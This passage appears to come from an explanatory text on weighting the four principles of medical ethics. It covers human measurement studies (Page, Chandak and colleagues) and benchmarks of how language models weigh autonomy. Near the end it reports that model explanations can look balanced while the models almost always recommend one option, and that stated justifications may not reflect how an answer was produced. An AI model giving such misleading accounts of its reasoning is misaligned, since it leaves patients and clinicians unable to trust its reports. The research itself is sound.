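Pontier and Hoorn chose their weights by hand, and METHAD learned its weights from ethicists' answers. Researchers can also measure how much importance people give to each principle. If the measured weights were stable and predicted people's decisions, they would be a better basis for a weighted sum than weights chosen by hand.

### Comparing principles in pairs

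In *The four principles*, Page (2012) measured how much weight 94 first-year psychology students at the University of Queensland gave to each principle. She used the analytic hierarchy process, which calculates weights from a person's comparisons of two things at a time.

Suppose a student compares three principles. The student says that non-maleficence is twice as important as autonomy and six times as important as beneficence, and that autonomy is three times as important as beneficence. Each answer goes into a table, with the reverse comparison as a fraction:

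| | Non-maleficence | Autonomy | Beneficence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Autonomy | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Beneficence | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.1 |

With three principles, the weights come from multiplying the numbers in each row and taking the cube root, which gives 2.29, 1.14 and 0.38. Dividing each by their total makes the weights add up to 1.

These answers are perfectly consistent, because 2 × 3 = 6. If the student had instead said that beneficence is twice as important as autonomy, the answers would conflict, and the weights would be 0.63 for non-maleficence, 0.17 for autonomy and 0.19 for beneficence. The method also gives a consistency ratio, which is 0 for perfectly consistent answers and 1 for random ones. The conflicting answers have a ratio of about 0.3. Page's students averaged 0.32, well above the recommended limit of 0.10, but the average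 weights stayed the same when she excluded the least consistent students.

Page used six principles because she separated truth-telling and confidentiality from autonomy. Each student compared all 15 pairs on a scale from 1 to 9. Non-maleficence had the highest average weight, 0.25, followed by autonomy, justice and confidentiality at 0.16 each, beneficence at 0.15 and truth-telling at 0.12. The weight of non-maleficence is about 1.6 times the next highest, though Page describes it as twice that of any other principle.

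Pontier and Hoorn put autonomy first and counted truthfulness and confidentiality as parts of it. The students ranked autonomy lower, but their weights for all three add up to 0.44. That total isn't a fair measure of autonomy, because dividing a principle into parts gives people more chances to favour it, so the ranking depends partly on how the principles are divided.

The students' averages can also serve as weights in Pontier and Hoorn's formula. If autonomy again has a weight of 1, non-maleficence has a weight of 1.56 and beneficence 0.94. With the autonomy rule, the program would then match five of the six expert verdicts. It would get the case of the religious patient with the fatal infection wrong, because trying again to persuade him would score 2.0 and accepting his refusal only 0.5, even with the bonus.

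No single set of weights describes the students well. One gave non-maleficence 0.48 and autonomy 0.07, while another gave confidentiality 0.47 and non-maleficence 0.07.

### Do the weights predict judgments?

The students read four medical scenarios before comparing the principles. One concerned a patient who wanted to end their own life, and another a blood transfusion for a child whose parents were Jehovah's Witnesses. A third involved IVF, and the last involved a doctor whose right to confidentiality conflicted with the safety of future patients. The students rated how ethical the action in each scenario was and whether they would do the same.

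If people apply their general weights to particular cases, students who give autonomy a high weight should judge the end-of-life case differently from those who give it a low weight. Page found a correlation of only 0.12 between that weight and the students' judgments of the case, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. None of the 24 correlations between a principle and a scenario was statistically significant. The largest, −0.17, would account for about 3 per cent of the variation in the students' ratings. The students' intentions showed the same pattern.

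With 94 students, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be significant, so Page could have missed a weak relationship but probably would have detected a strong one. She favors the explanation that nobody has a good model of how people use principles when they decide, and she suggests that the details of a case may change how much each principle matters.

Page's result has another possible explanation. Pontier and Hoorn's formula multiplies each weight by a facilitation belief, which is how far the reasoner believes an action would help or hinder the principle, and Page did not ask the students for these beliefs. Two students could give autonomy the same weight and still disagree about the transfusion, because one thinks that parents exercise the child's autonomy and the other doesn't. Her result therefore shows that these weights predict little on their own, but it doesn't test the formula.

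Page describes an earlier study by Landau and Osmo, which also found that people rank principles differently from case to case. Israeli social workers ranked twelve principles, and 45 per cent put protection of life first, but they agreed on little else. Other researchers had found that medical students were generally more beneficent than law students. Among Page's own students, those with more years at university gave autonomy somewhat more weight. These studies used different lists and methods, so comparing them can't show whether one country values autonomy more than another.

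### Working backwards from physicians' choices

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, inferred weights from decisions instead of asking about principles in the abstract. They wrote 50 clinical dilemmas with two medically reasonable options each and asked 25 physicians in the United States to choose. Every option has a tag for each of the four principles: 1 if it promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. A statistical procedure then finds the weights that best reproduce the choices:

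Log-odds of choosing option 1 = sum over the principles of weight × (tag for option 1 − tag for option 2)

The right-hand side is the difference between two morality scores, calculated as in Pontier and Hoorn's program. The left-hand side turns that difference into a probability, so that a small advantage makes an option slightly more likely to be chosen, rather than certain to be. Chandak and colleagues then convert the weights to shares that add up to 100 per cent.

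For the physicians as a group, autonomy had a share of 44 per cent, beneficence 29, non-maleficence 15 and justice 13. Like Pontier and Hoorn, these physicians put autonomy first, but they gave beneficence more weight than non-maleficence. The shares can't go directly into the formula, because converting the underlying weights into shares exaggerates the differences between them. Autonomy's share is about three times that of non-maleficence, but its underlying weight is only 0.28 higher.

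The physicians also differed from each other, with autonomy's share ranging from 17 to 81 per cent. Autonomy came first for 12 physicians and beneficence for 11. Only five had Pontier and Hoorn's full order of autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence. However, each physician's estimate rests on just 50 choices, and for 14 of the 25 physicians the data could not rule out equal weights for all four principles.

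In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70 per cent of the physicians' votes. That disagreement partly reflects how Chandak and colleagues selected the cases. Physicians rejected 60 of the 110 candidates, often because the patient's capacity to decide, or a surrogate's authority, already resolved the dilemma. This removed some cases in which doctors treat a competent patient's decision as final. The weights measure how physicians balance the principles when no such rule settles the matter, so they can't show whether a program needs an autonomy rule.

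Pontier and Hoorn's test did not show whether different people would assign similar facilitation beliefs. Chandak and colleagues had eight physicians tag the cases again without seeing the original tags or each other's, although these physicians had helped to build or approve the cases. On average, two physicians agreed on 59 per cent of the tags. Most disagreements were about whether an option affected a principle, and only 17 per cent were about whether it promoted or violated the principle. If physicians differ this much over three possible values, a scale with five or more may be hard to apply consistently.

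### Predicting crimes

In a 2013 experiment by Pontier, Van Gelder and De Vries, 153 people estimated how likely they would be to make criminal choices. They also rated how risky each choice seemed and how bad it would make them feel. A questionnaire measured their Honesty-Humility, a personality trait that covers sincerity, modesty and an aversion to fraud. The researchers found weights that predicted decisions, but these were not weights for autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence.

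The researchers built a simulated agent for each participant. They based the agent's weight for morality on the person's Honesty-Humility and split the remaining weight between personal gain and emotion.

In a hypothetical case, someone finds a wallet. Keeping it scores 0.8 lower on morality than returning it, but 0.5 higher on personal gain and 0.3 higher on emotion. An honest person's agent might give morality a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each. Keeping the wallet then scores −0.48 + 0.10 + 0.06 = −0.32 relative to returning it, so the agent returns it. If morality has a weight of only 0.2 and the others 0.4 each, keeping the wallet scores −0.16 + 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.16, so the agent keeps it.

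The full model did better than its moral, rational or emotional parts on the half of the participants held back for testing, and Pontier and colleagues describe its prediction error as relatively low. But a model can predict people accurately and still be a bad guide to what they should do. The second agent above is useful to a criminologist because it keeps the wallet when a dishonest person would, but a robot that used the same weights as a moral standard would advise dishonest people to steal.

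Likewise, a failed prediction doesn't show that the weights are wrong as a standard. Page's students did not appear to follow their stated weights, but they may have judged the scenarios badly. Neither experiment measured how the choices would affect anyone's well-being.

### ChatGPT and the refused caesarean

Language models can also give advice about the four principles without anyone assigning explicit weights to the principles. In 2023, Rahimzadeh and colleagues gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, the case of a woman in labour at 36 weeks. Her obstetrician recommends a caesarean section because a complication could endanger her and the baby, but she refuses.

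ChatGPT wrote a paragraph on each principle and did not recommend either course. Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, thinks ChatGPT handled beneficence and justice well but made grave mistakes about autonomy and non-maleficence. It repeatedly confused what the woman wanted with what was medically indicated. It also implied that overriding her refusal for her own sake was ethically equivalent to overriding it when the baby's life was also at stake. Meier, who led the team behind METHAD, holds that protecting a third party may sometimes outweigh a competent refusal, but protecting the patient alone may not. Whether a baby's interests can ever justify forced surgery is disputed.

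Pontier and Hoorn's program would also treat the two versions of the case the same way. The risk of the woman's own death already puts both welfare beliefs at −1, so the baby's death can't lower them further. If her refusal is fully autonomous, the program accepts it in both versions.

METHAD had trouble with competent refusals too, until its designers added more examples. Meier says that METHAD and ChatGPT are hard to compare numerically, because METHAD works with numbers and ChatGPT with prose. He also objects that chatbots often list arguments without reaching a recommendation. ChatGPT's answer in 2023 did this, but the models that Chandak and colleagues tested in 2026 gave a recommendation in all but nine of 6,000 responses. When the researchers stopped instructing ten of the models to choose, about 99 per cent of the responses still recommended one of the options.

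### How much weight newer models give autonomy

Chandak and colleagues put the same 50 dilemmas to twelve language models, ten times each, and asked them to answer as an experienced physician. All twelve gave autonomy a smaller share than the physicians did as a group. The table shows the physicians and a selection of the models:

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Non-maleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
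| 25 physicians, pooled | 44% | 29% | 15% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 36% | 22% | 11% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 29% | 16% | 11% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21% | 22% | 53% | 5% |
| Grok 4 | 8% | 43% | 9% | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 68% | 12% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12% | 69% | 13% | 6% |

In addition to the original twelve models, the researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 to see how much a newer version would differ from GPT-5.2.

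One dilemma is whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. Holding the patient promotes beneficence and non-maleficence but violates autonomy and justice. If the alternative does the exact opposite, the formula gives a 46 per cent chance of choosing the hold under the physicians' pooled weights and a 76 per cent chance under GPT-5.2's.

Eight of the twelve models gave beneficence the most weight, and none gave autonomy the most. Six gave autonomy less weight than any individual physician did. However, when Chandak and colleagues compared whole sets of weights, eight models were as close to the pooled physician weights as 95 per cent of individual physicians were. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro, were further away.

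These underweightings are measured against the weights of 25 volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres, not against a correct set of weights. They also depend on the tags. When the researchers recalculated the weights with the physicians' new tags, only two of the twelve models kept the same full order of the four principles. The models' distances from the physicians were more stable. Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were still the closest, and GPT-5.2 was still among the furthest.

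In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) found a different order. They gave eleven models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 208 cases about rare diseases. Each case sets one principle against another, and the model replies with a single letter. In one case, a woman whose disorder is making it harder for her to walk asks for an experimental gene therapy. It might improve her mobility, but it has irreversibly harmed nearly as many patients as it has helped.

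The models in Zhao and colleagues' study chose justice most often, in 57 to 70 per cent of the cases where it was at stake, mainly by dividing resources equally. When autonomy conflicted directly with beneficence, they consistently chose autonomy, whereas most of the models in Chandak and colleagues' test gave beneficence more weight. The instruction to answer as a physician may explain part of the difference. The focus on rare diseases may also contribute, because families often know more about these diseases than their doctors do, which gives a model another reason to follow the families' wishes. Zhao and colleagues had no human comparison group, so their results can't show whether the models give autonomy too much weight.

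Zhao and colleagues also report that the odds of GPT models choosing the autonomy option were 5.7 times higher when an individual was deciding than when a committee was. For example, a model that chose autonomy in 30 per cent of committee cases would choose it in 71 per cent of individual cases. They interpret this as deference to authority, but they did not change only the decision-maker within the same case. About nine in ten of the GPT models' responses to justice cases concerned committees, so autonomy was probably weighed against justice much more often in committee cases. The competing principle may therefore explain some of the apparent effect of authority.

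According to *PrinciplismQA* (2025), most models do best on autonomy and justice and worst on beneficence, and often put a patient's choice or fairness ahead of the best medical outcome. The scores measure how well a model answers questions about a principle, not how much weight it gives that principle in its decisions, so they don't show that models overweight autonomy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, scored 0.49 on knowledge questions about beneficence but 0.70 on practical ones, the same as its practical score for autonomy. Additional training on medical material substantially improved results on beneficence.

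Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, concentrated on autonomy. They compared three models from 2024 with the majority view of five physicians on 44 yes-or-no cases about matters such as consent, confidentiality and refusal of treatment. ChatGPT-4o agreed with the physicians on 27 cases, Llama 3.1 on 26 and Gemini 1.5 on 22, no better than chance. After the researchers revised the prompts, agreement rose to 39 cases for ChatGPT-4o, 40 for Llama and 38 for Gemini.

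In one case, a teacher brings a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needs non-urgent surgery. Gemini first answered that the surgeon could proceed because surgery was in her interest. The revised question hinted at the answer by asking whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", and Gemini then answered no, because her parents had to consent. The researchers also revised their prompts until the models stopped improving on the same 44 cases used for the final scores, so those scores probably overstate how well the models would do on new cases.

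Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, asked five models whether to carry out the proposed action in 60 short dilemmas. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 said yes 39 to 44 per cent of the time, and the much smaller Llama-3-8B 17 per cent. Pairs of models agreed in 79 per cent of comparisons. The cases have no reference answers, and a yes can support autonomy in one case and violate it in another, so these rates don't show how much weight a model gives any principle. Repeating the questions doesn't show this either. Llama-3-8B gave the same answer all three times in every case, though it differed most from the other models.

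### Reading the weights

Anyone can read the weights in Pontier and Hoorn's program and predict which refusals it will accept. METHAD's weights are harder to follow, but an ethicist can check whether each connection has the expected direction and strength.

None of the billions of numerical weights in a language model is labelled "autonomy". Chandak and colleagues consider it an open question whether models represent the four principles internally in a way that influences their decisions. A doctor who uses a language model can see only its recommendations and the stated reasons for them.

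Those reasons can be misleading. In Chandak and colleagues' test, the models' explanations mentioned an average of 86 per cent of the relevant principles, counting both sides of each dilemma equally. Yet the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82 per cent of the cases, including many that divided the physicians. A patient could read a balanced discussion and not realise that the model would almost never recommend the other option. Meier adds that a chatbot's stated justification may not reflect why it produced its answer. He would like a tool that combines a precise numerical judgment with a verbal justification, but generated text added to METHAD's output might not reflect how METHAD reached its number.

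Experiments can reveal more than stated reasons do. Chandak and colleagues rewrote one ethically important phrase at a time and checked whether three models changed their recommendations. Repeating the original case changed 3 per cent of the answers, and paraphrasing it changed fewer than 9 per cent on average. Reversing the meaning of the phrase, for example by making the patient prefer the other treatment, changed 23 per cent. The models therefore responded to the content of the cases, although most reversals did not change the recommendation. A hospital could run this test on its own cases to measure how often a patient's refusal changes the advice.

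The test would have to be repeated whenever the model changed. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, autonomy's share doubled, justice's share fell by more than half, and the majority recommendation changed in six of the 50 cases. In Pontier and Hoorn's program, the weights stay the same until somebody edits them.
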